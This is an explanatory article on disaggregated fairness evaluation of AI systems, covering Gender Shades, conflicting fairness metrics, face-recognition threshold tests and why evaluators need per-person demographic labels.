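# Disaggregated evaluation in AI fairness auditing and the demographic data it requires

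## What a disaggregated evaluation is

A disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately for different groups of people and compares the results. More commonly, AI evaluators report a single figure for everyone in the test data. Researchers, companies and journalists use disaggregated evaluations to find out whether a system that works well on average works badly for some of the people who depend on it. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the method "conceptually simple", and the arithmetic is easy. It is harder to decide which groups to compare and on what data, and then to find data that records who belongs to each group.

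A disaggregated evaluation starts with a table of test records, with one row per person. Each row needs four items, which researchers usually write as letters. X is the input the system receives. A is a demographic attribute, such as race, sex or age, that places the person in a group. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the system's output, its prediction of Y. For example, a bank might use a model to predict which borrowers will repay. X is a borrower's income, debts and payment history, A might be her sex, Y is whether she repaid, and Ŷ is what the model predicted when she applied. Comparing Ŷ with Y shows whether the model was right about her, and A shows which group to count that result under. The evaluator needs A for this even if the model never received it as an input.

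Barocas and colleagues illustrate why results should be sorted by group with a test set of 100 people, 90 in group A and 10 in group B. The system judges everyone in group A correctly and everyone in group B wrongly. Its overall accuracy, the share of all people it judges correctly, is 90%, even though its accuracy is 100% for group A and zero for group B. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by group size: 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. A group that makes up a tenth of the data can lower the total by at most ten points. If the test set had held 50 people from each group, the same system would have scored 50%.

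An evaluator first chooses whether to test a whole system or part of one. A speech recogniser, for example, contains an acoustic model, which deals with sounds, and a language model, which deals with how words go together. Testing the whole recogniser comes closer to what users will experience, while testing one component can help locate the cause of a gap between groups. But it can also miss failures elsewhere in the system. A face identification program works only on faces that a detection program has already found, so testing it only on detected faces leaves out everyone the detector missed.

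Next, the evaluator chooses the groups and the metric. A group can be defined by one attribute, such as women, or by two or more, such as Black women. A group defined by two or more attributes is called an intersectional group. The metric measures performance, such as accuracy or an error rate, and its value within one group is called a group metric.

The evaluator then needs a dataset. Barocas and colleagues describe four ways to get one: reuse a dataset built for another purpose, scrape a new one from the web, take records from the setting where the system is in use, or collect data from people directly. Reuse is quick and cheap, but existing datasets often contain few people from small groups and often lack any label for A. Direct collection costs far more than the alternatives, but it lets the evaluator recruit enough people from each group, ask them which group they belong to, and obtain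 their consent.

The evaluator then splits the rows by A, computes the metric within each group and compares the values, usually with a disparity measure, a number that summarises how far apart the groups are. In the example of the 100 people, the difference in accuracy is 100 percentage points.

### What the results can establish

Evaluators can use these steps to study either actual or potential disparities, a distinction made by Barocas and colleagues. ProPublica, an American newsroom, studied actual disparities in COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Its reporters used the scores that particular defendants had already received. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied potential disparities in 2019, when it tested commercial face-recognition programs to learn how they might affect people in general who encounter them.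 Actual disparities are usually easier to study because the evaluator knows exactly whom the finding is about, whereas a claim about potential disparities must also hold for people outside the dataset.

Barocas and colleagues also separate confirmatory from exploratory evaluations. A confirmatory evaluation resembles a scientific experiment. The evaluator states a hypothesis in advance, such as that a face-recognition program fails more often on women than on men, and designs the test to rule out other explanations for any gap by accounting for everything else that could affect performance. Suppose every photograph of a person in glasses is also badly lit, and the program does poorly on those photographs. The evaluator cannot tell whether the glasses or the lighting caused the errors, and if one group wears glasses more often, the failure will look like a difference between groups. An exploratory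 evaluation has less strict controls. It can find gaps that deserve a proper test, but it cannot provide conclusive evidence about them. Barocas and colleagues consider most of the famous disaggregated evaluations exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so difficult to design.

Barocas and colleagues deliberately avoid calling a disaggregated evaluation an "audit", although many writers do. In other industries, an audit is an official examination with agreed participants, responsibilities and expectations, and auditors typically look at procedures and documentation as well as at what a system produces. A disaggregated evaluation examines only the system's performance, though it could form one part of an audit. Raji and co-workers proposed a framework for companies auditing their own AI, with five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and Barocas and colleagues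 suggest that the evaluation would most likely belong to testing. A company could compare error rates correctly and still fail an audit, for example because nobody had documented what the system was for.

Disaggregated evaluation does not cover some harms. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman may reinforce a stereotype without making a mistake that an error rate would count. Barocas and colleagues leave outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people to other kinds of test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of published evaluations, likewise separates "disparate performance" from bias, stereotypes and representational harms. A good result in one category is not evidence about the other.

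### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made the method famous, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, as they stood in April and May 2017. The photograph was X and the program's answer, male or female, was Ŷ. Gender was both the true outcome Y and, together with skin type, part of the attribute A.

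Existing face datasets were of little use for this purpose because they included so few darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark (22 of 500), and 7.4% of those in Adience, a dataset made for testing gender classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), all with a high share of women in parliament. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the new dataset.

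They labelled skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and skin tone varies widely within each category. A dermatologist assigned the definitive labels on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The gender labels were not self-reported; annotators based them on names, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", and appearance.

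The table gives the error rates, meaning the percentage of each group's faces that the program assigned to the wrong gender.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
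| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the top row would have thought all three products were fairly reliable. The rows for gender alone and skin type alone show large gaps but can still mislead. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so its much worse overall result on darker skin came entirely from its results for women. Across the three products, darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of errors.

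Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether the gap arose because the African portraits were worse photographs, since the European ones tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. They repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and who included people with both lighter and darker skin. Error rates for darker-skinned women were again between 23.8% and 36.0%, and no other group's exceeded 5.7%. Only 91 people in this subset had lighter skin, so the very low figures for them are less certain than those for the full dataset, but the pattern is the same. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully explain the gap. They suggested that darker skin might go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data.

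Barocas and colleagues add that the study did not account for age, facial expression, hairstyle or glasses, so by their criteria it was exploratory. Although Buolamwini and Gebru called it an audit, it examined only outputs. Neither point casts doubt on the gap in these portraits, but its cause and its size on other photographs remain open questions.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the test again in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. The retest added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, whose programs misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The contrast suggests that public naming spurred the three companies to act, but it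 doesn't prove this, because there were no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos to compare with the new ones. The improvement may also have been smaller on other faces, since the retest used the same portraits.

Microsoft and IBM later dropped their gender classifiers, even though the error rates had improved. In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering gender classification in its general face-analysis service, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Its stated reasons included the risk that customers would use such predictions to stereotype people or deny them services, a risk that remains even when a classifier is equally accurate for everyone. IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic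 Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded. The group has stopped distributing the portraits because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, now protects many of them. It instead offers the programs' original responses, so other researchers can re-examine the 2017 results but can't test a new program on the same faces.

### From drug trials to model cards

The practice of reporting results by group came to AI from other fields, especially medicine. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), a rule from the US drug regulator, requires companies to present evidence of a drug's safety and effectiveness by gender, age and race. The agency had found that about half of applications lacked consistent analysis of this kind. The rule applies only to data that companies have already collected, and one critic objected at the time that it would do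 nothing where a company had no such data. The requirement still stands, and the FDA's *Modification of Certain Terminology in Title 21*, proposed in May 2026, would change only its wording, replacing "gender" with "sex".

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, citing the 1998 rule as a precedent. A model card is a one- or two-page document that a developer publishes alongside a model. It describes the model's intended uses and gives its performance for single groups and for intersectional ones. The paper's sample card, for a smile detector, showed that when the program classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card gave no results by race or skin type because the public photo dataset used for it had no labels for either.

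The model card format caught on, as the some 32,000 cards analyzed in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) show. But cards often omit the group results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in them.

Reuel and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 to grade the detail in reports that developers released with 186 foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. From the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the quarterly average grade for reporting on disparate performance never rose above 1, which meant a vague mention without details. Reports by outside evaluators were much more detailed, averaging 2.64 across all seven kinds of social impact in the survey, compared with 0.77 for the developers' reports.

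## The metrics compared and the ways of measuring a gap

After sorting the test records by group, an evaluator must choose what to calculate within each group and how to express the gap between the results. Either choice can change the evaluator's conclusion about the system.

Most of the common metrics are for systems that predict yes or no. Ŷ = 1 means the system predicts yes, for example that a borrower will repay her loan, and Y = 1 means she does repay it. A correct yes is a true positive, a mistaken yes is a false positive and a mistaken no is a false negative. Researchers often call people who get a yes "selected", whether the result is a loan or a police visit.

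| Metric | How to calculate it within a group | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ everyone | A, Ŷ |
| True positive rate | True positives ÷ everyone with Y = 1 | A, Y, Ŷ |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone with Y = 0 | A, Y, Ŷ |
| Positive predictive value | True positives ÷ everyone selected | A, Y, Ŷ |
| Calibration | Among people with the same score, compare the score with the share who have Y = 1 | A, Y, the score behind Ŷ |
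| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words ÷ words actually spoken | A, Y, Ŷ |

Of these metrics, only the selection rate does not require the true outcome. An employer can calculate it on the day it makes its decisions, without waiting to see who does the job well. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on selection rates. But a selection rate does not show whether the system chose the right people.

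Calculating true and false positive rates requires outcomes for everyone, including the people the system turned down. Those outcomes can be impossible to get. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can still calculate the positive predictive value, which requires outcomes only for the borrowers it accepted.

Calibration applies to systems that give a score, such as a 20% risk of a heart attack. That score is well calibrated for a group if about 20 of every 100 members who receive it have a heart attack. If the figure is 20 in one group and 35 in another, a doctor who treats everyone with the same score alike will undertreat the second group.

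Word error rate is the usual metric for speech recognition, where Y is a correct transcript and Ŷ is the program's. If a speaker says "please call my sister tonight" and the program writes "please call my system", it gets one word wrong and misses another, so the rate is two errors in five words, or 40%. Added words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.

Several fairness criteria require a metric to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal predictive values. A system usually cannot satisfy all three, although each sounds reasonable.

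### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose an employer tests a hiring program on 2,000 trainees, 1,000 from each of two groups. The program predicts who will pass the final exam, and all the trainees then take it. The share who pass, called the base rate, is 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 2. The program has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
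|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| True positives | 240 | 80 |
| False negatives | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | 70 | 90 |
| True negatives | 630 | 810 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 31% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% |

The program satisfies equalized odds because it correctly identifies 80% of passes and 90% of failures in both groups. It falls well short of demographic parity, as it selects members of group 2 only 0.55 times as often as members of group 1. Predictive value also differs, since a selected trainee from group 1 will probably pass, while one from group 2 is more likely to fail than to pass. Accuracy is slightly higher for group 2, but only because a larger share of its members fail and the program identifies failures more reliably than passes.

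The differences come from the base rates. Group 2 has 900 people who fail, and a 10% error rate among them produces 90 false positives. It has only 100 who pass, so the program can find at most 100 true positives and in fact finds 80. In general, if p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = (p × TPR) ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

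If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, their predictive values must differ. The employer could raise group 2's predictive value to 77% while still selecting 80 of its trainees who would pass, but only by cutting the group's false positive rate to about 2.6%. Trainees who were going to fail would then be almost four times as likely to be selected in group 1 as in group 2.

Chouldechova published this impossibility result in 2017. If the base rates differ and the classifier makes some correct selections and some false ones, then true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values cannot all be equal across the groups. The result does not apply to a classifier with no false positives, since its positive predictive value is 100% for every group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores in 2016. If a score is calibrated in every group,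 its average cannot be equal across groups both for people who turn out positive and for people who turn out negative, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, prompted much of this work. Bargh and colleagues recount that its makers designed it to satisfy predictive parity, while its critics looked at error rates. The critics found that it was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. Both sides could be right about their numbers because they were using different metrics, and they disagreed about which ones mattered.

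Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in their selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which in the example is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, meaning that the system selects people who will pass and people who will fail at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank that has 8,000 mortgage applicants. The repayment rate is 33% in one group and 10% in the other, and the bank selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each. It meets both criteria, but its selections are no better than random. A perfect classifier fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ, because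 its selection rates equal the base rates.

These results concern exact equality. In practice an evaluator might accept small gaps on several metrics, but narrowing the gap on one can widen it on another. *MIFair* (2026) trained models on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, while penalising them for differences in accuracy between groups. As the penalty grew, the accuracy gaps nearly disappeared. Selection rates became only slightly more equal, and the gap in the study's error-rate measure grew substantially.

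Someone has to decide which metric fits the use, which *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes as an unavoidable normative choice. It helps to ask what harm each error does, and to whom. When someone's phone fails to recognise her face, she can try again. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, pointed out in 2019 that a false match in a police search puts the wrong person on a list of people to investigate. By March 2026, there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to such misidentifications, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. For police searches, the false positive rate is therefore an obvious metric to start with.

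### Difference, ratio and worst group

With two groups, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other or divide one by the other. With more than two, evaluators commonly report the difference or ratio between the largest and smallest values, or only the result for the worst-served group.

| | Error rates | Largest minus smallest | Largest ÷ smallest | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1%, 2%, 5% | 4 points | 5.0 | 5% |
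| System 2 | 10%, 12%, 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 15% |
| System 3 | 12%, 12%, 12% | 0 points | 1.0 | 12% |

System 3 is the most equal by both the difference and the ratio, yet every group would be better off with system 1. Those two measures depend only on how far apart the groups are. The worst-group value favors system 1 because it depends on how good the service is, but it doesn't measure the gap between groups, so a system with a 5% error rate for all three groups would score the same as system 1. Whether system 1 or system 2 ranks as more equal depends on whether the evaluator uses the difference or the ratio.

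When errors are rare, the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even if the difference is small. If a face-recognition program wrongly matches 0.001% of pairs of strangers in one group and 0.01% in another, the difference is only 0.009 percentage points, but the second rate is ten times the first. Over 10 million such comparisons in each group, the program would make 100 false matches in the first and 1,000 in the second. Reporting the difference and the ratio, along with the rates themselves, lets readers judge whether the gap matters at the scale of use.

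The best-known ratio test is the American four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies set out in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that the procedure disadvantages the group, which is called adverse impact. The hiring program above has a ratio of 0.55. It selects 170 people from group 2 and would have to select 248 to reach 0.8. New York City's audit law for hiring software uses the same kind of ratio but sets no minimum.

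The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can be evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not be if it rests on small numbers. The result also depends on comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. The same program rejects 69% of group 1 and 83% of group 2, a ratio of 0.83, so an employer who applied the test to rejections would pass with the same decisions.

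Evaluators have more choices to make when they compare intersectional groups. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Base Metric* that n groups make n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so six groups make 15 pairs and 24 groups make 276. To get a single score, the evaluator has to decide how to compare groups, how to combine the comparisons, and whether to give some more weight. Most existing work uses the worst disparity by default. Monnier and colleagues argue that this is defensible in settings such as healthcare, where the worst outcome may matter most, but that an evaluator elsewhere may care more about broad equality. Changing how the comparisons are combined can reverse the ranking of two models.

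Kearns and co-workers instead proposed weighting each group's disparity by the group's size. This makes the score less sensitive to groups too small to measure reliably, but serious harm to a small group then hardly affects the score, much as it hardly affects overall accuracy.

### How the threshold changes the gap

Many systems calculate a score and use a threshold to convert it into a yes or no. Face-recognition programs, for example, score how alike two faces are and report a match if the score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed matches. It can also change which groups the errors fall on.

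The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the program then used to search the Police National Database for people in photographs. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, who had stated their own ethnicity and gender. It searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The right person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore false.

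The table gives the results for Black and white volunteers. The hit rate is the share of searches that found the right person, and the last two columns compare the false positive rates.

| Threshold | Hit rate, Black | Hit rate, white | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | none |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 | none |
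| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 | about 138 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 | 4.4 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the groups differ only in hit rate, most widely between Asian volunteers (97.9%) and Black volunteers (86.9%). At 0.70, the hit rates are practically equal, but the program returns a false match for half of the Black volunteers' searches. As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference in false positive rates grows sevenfold while the ratio shrinks from about 138 to 4.4, so someone could accurately report that the disparity became much worse or much better, depending on the measure. The ratio of 138 is unreliable because the 0.04% rate in its denominator has a standard error just as large.

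Splitting the groups further by gender gives a false positive rate at 0.80 of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The high rate for Black people therefore came almost entirely from women, much as it had for Face++ in *Gender Shades*.

The National Physical Laboratory also considered whom the errors would harm. In this kind of search, the person in the submitted photograph is unknown, and a false match mainly affects someone else whose picture is in the database and who may become a suspect. Matches tend to resemble the person searched for, so who is wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the people the program wrongly returned as the best match. White men accounted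 for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong matches.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version of Cognitec's software dated from 2020 and that the company had since released several updates. For its new matching service, the Home Office chose a program from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found that the program made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale. Gaps between groups appeared above and below that range. At a stricter threshold of 7727, the hit rate was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. At a looser threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 6.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, although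 that difference could have been due to chance.

An accurate program can avoid trading one kind of error for another, at least on these mostly clear, well-posed photographs. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold, so the error-free range might be narrower, or absent, for blurry security camera images. Police also have reasons to prefer a looser search. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

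The international standard for demographic tests of biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends using one threshold for all groups, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). Some researchers instead pick the best threshold for each group and compare the resulting accuracies. This makes a system look fairer than it is, because a real border gate or phone would have to identify a person's group before applying the right threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the standard calls for both differences and ratios between groups for each kind of error but does not prescribe a single fairness score.

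To study false matches in *FRTE Demographics*, its continuing test of face-recognition programs, NIST sets each program's threshold so that the program wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs overall. It then calculates the rate for pairs of people who share one of two sexes, one of five age groups and one of five regions of birth. The results include the worst group's rate divided by the best group's and by the average, as well as the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from studies of income. Region of birth differs from race, so a Black woman born in Poland would count as Eastern European.

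In 2019, NIST reported that gaps in false positives were much larger than gaps in false negatives across many, but not all, of the programs it studied. NIST last updated its online table of gaps in March 2025. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the leading programs had changed in NIST's latest results for programs that compare one face with another, but the demographic disparities persisted.

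### When metrics disagree about the same system

Several studies from 2026 examined how often such choices matter in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested methods that adjust a model's decisions to make them more equal, on datasets from eight fields. On the Agricultural dataset, the adjustment brought the ratio of selection rates to within 5% of equality while the difference in selection rates tripled. The difference can grow without changing the ratio if all the rates rise by the same factor. For example, if rates of 20% and 21% rise to 60% and 63%, the ratio stays the same but the difference grows from one percentage point to three.

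The study also shows how much the largest-minus-smallest gap can depend on a few people. On COMPAS data, one model had an error-rate gap of 1.000, the largest possible, before any adjustment. When the researchers left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together contained 8 of the 1,235 people in the test, the gap fell to 0.296.

The choice of metric can also change how whole systems rank. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compared two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, without separating results by group. FaceNet did better on a score that averages performance over all thresholds (0.985 against 0.979), but ArcFace did better at a strict threshold that allows one false match per thousand. An evaluator who compared groups using the averaged score could miss a gap at the threshold in use.

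*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) also tested FaceNet and ArcFace, and proposed a Fairness Disagreement Index on which zero means that all metrics agree. Depending on the threshold, FaceNet scored between 1.10 and 1.14 and ArcFace between 0.99 and 1.05, which Alsayed took as evidence of substantial disagreement. The study had no demographic labels and sorted people in a public photo collection into four groups by the first letter of their names, so its results describe how the metrics behave and can't show bias against any demographic group.

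Even as a study of metrics, it is weak evidence. In the detailed results for the four groups, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the groups in the same order, from best to worst. The index may be high only because a high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. If it ranks groups by the raw numbers, it counts that difference in direction as disagreement, and the published figures give a score of about 0.9. Converting accuracy to an error rate first reduces the score to about 0.02. The accuracies are also inconsistent with the error rates. A group with a 5% false positive rate and a 3% false negative rate must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but the table gives 90%.

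*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 bias tests of language models into one score, giving medical and legal uses three times the weight of chatbots. Many of the tests had no demographic labels for real people and instead changed details such as the gender or ethnicity mentioned in a prompt. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked second of eight models without the weights and fourth with them, although its table puts GPT-4.1 fifth with the weights. But GPT-4.1's 12 published scores average 48.6, not the 60.3 given as its unweighted result, and on plain averages it ranked fifth before any weighting.

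In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (2026) reports that the testing company Fime studied 19 fairness metrics for face recognition and concluded that none can reliably assess demographic bias on its own. The stronger evidence for that view comes from the algebra of base rates and from tests such as the National Physical Laboratory's, where anyone can recalculate the gap from the published rates.

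## Why the comparison needs each person's group membership

Every metric in the previous section requires the demographic attribute of each person in the test data. Collecting that attribute can be expensive and intrusive, but evaluators generally cannot avoid it by, for example, combining a system's total number of errors with census figures on the population it serves, however much data they have.

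A group metric is an average over the members of one group. The error rate for group B, for example, is

error rate for B = (members of B whom the system judged wrongly) ÷ (all members of B).

A census or survey might supply the denominator. The numerator counts people who belong to B and whom the system judged wrongly. An evaluator who knows how many people meet each condition still does not know how many meet both. Statisticians call the full table of combinations the joint distribution and the separate totals the marginals. Many joint distributions can share the same marginals, so someone usually has to match attributes to outcomes person by person, at least for a representative sample, to find the true one.

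Suppose a system judges 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and makes 100 errors. The evaluator knows these totals but not which people the errors affected. The table shows four of the possibilities.

| Errors in B | B's error rate | A's error rate | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.5% | −12.5 points |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 50 | 25% | 6.25% | +18.75 points |
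| 100 | 50% | 0% | +50 points |

B's error rate can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and A's from 0 to 12.5%. If k is the number of errors in B, B's rate minus A's is k/200 − (100 − k)/800, which ranges from −12.5 to +50 percentage points. The same totals are therefore consistent with a system that makes errors on half of group B, one that has the same error rate in both groups, and one that makes errors only in group A.

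With a million people in the same proportions, the range would be just as wide. Statisticians call such a gap "not identified" because even unlimited data of this kind could not determine its value. The range for the difference does narrow when errors are rarer. If the system had made only 10 errors, the gap would lie between −1.25 and +5 points. But either group's error rate could still be zero, so the totals would put no useful limit on the ratio between the two rates.

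Few organisations have the demographic labels they need. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that disaggregated evaluations "typically require member-level demographic data", meaning one record per person. LinkedIn, where they work, has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members. Encryption can let two teams match their records without seeing each other's, but the records must still be matched.

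### Attributes and outcomes in separate files

An evaluator often has more than totals. For example, a bank has its applicants' surnames, postcodes and loan decisions but not their race, while a census agency has the racial make-up of each postcode. The two files cannot be joined person by person, but they share some variables. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) worked out exactly how much an evaluator can learn from two such files.

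Z denotes the shared variables. For each value of Z, such as one postcode, the evaluator knows what share of people belong to group B and what share the bank approved. These shares give the row and column totals of a table with four unknown cells: approved and rejected members of B, and approved and rejected members of A. The totals provide only three independent equations, so one cell can still vary.

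The share of people who are both in group B and approved can vary only within limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If p is the share of people in B and q is the share approved, the share who are both is at most the smaller of p and q. It is at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. In a postcode where 70% of applicants belong to B and the bank approves 60%, between 30% and 60% of all applicants must be approved members of B. The lower limit is 30% because the two shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of applicants must be counted in both.

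Kallus and colleagues combine these limits across all values of Z to find the smallest range that contains every gap consistent with both files. Deriving a range when the data don't determine a single value is called partial identification. For example, suppose the 1,000 people above live in two districts, and nearly everyone in the East belongs to group B.

| District | People | Members of B | Errors | Possible errors in B |
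|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 200 | 180 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| West | 800 | 20 | 40 | 0 to 20 |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 40 to 80 |

Only 20 people in the East belong to A, so at least 40 of the 60 errors there must affect members of B. B's overall error rate is now between 20% and 40%, A's is between 2.5% and 7.5%, and the gap is between 12.5 and 37.5 percentage points. Even without knowing any individual's group, the evaluator can be certain that the system does worse on B.

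Milder segregation may not narrow the range at all. Suppose each district has 500 people. The East has 150 members of B and 60 errors, and the West has 50 members of B and 40 errors. B could account for all the errors in both districts or for none of them, so the range for the gap is again −12.5 to +50 points. The district is related to both group membership and errors in this example, but too weakly to rule anything out.

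The example also shows why comparing areas, a common shortcut when nobody has individual labels, can mislead. The East has more members of B and a higher error rate, 12% against 8%, but every error could have affected a member of A. The area rates therefore don't show whether the system does worse on B. Statisticians call this the ecological inference problem. Comparing areas can still show that a system performs worse in one place than in another, which may matter in itself and may suggest where to collect labels.

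Kallus and colleagues prove that the data can identify the gap as a single number only if every value of the shared variables, Z, perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome. Otherwise, the data leave a range of possible gaps, which is narrower when the shared variables are good predictors.

An evaluator can also get a single number by assuming that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same Z. In the segregated example, both groups would then have a 30% error rate in the East and a 5% error rate in the West, for an overall gap of about 22 points. But this rules out any difference between neighbours from different groups, which may be what the evaluator is looking for. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic in many settings because a few shared variables, such as surname and location, are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with a lending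 decision. The objection applies to methods such as BISG, which estimates race from those two variables.

They tested their bounds on American mortgage records that included applicants' self-reported race, so they could compare each range with the true gap. The outcomes file contained 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012 by white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They hid the race labels in this file and linked it to race only through county, income or both. The ranges for the gap in approval rates always contained the true value, but they were wide and all included zero. Even with the racial make-up and approval rate of every county, an evaluator could not have told which groups the lenders approved more often. Sampling error was small, so the ranges were wide almost entirely because race and outcomes were not linked for individual applicants.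 The records had no surnames, which might have narrowed the ranges.

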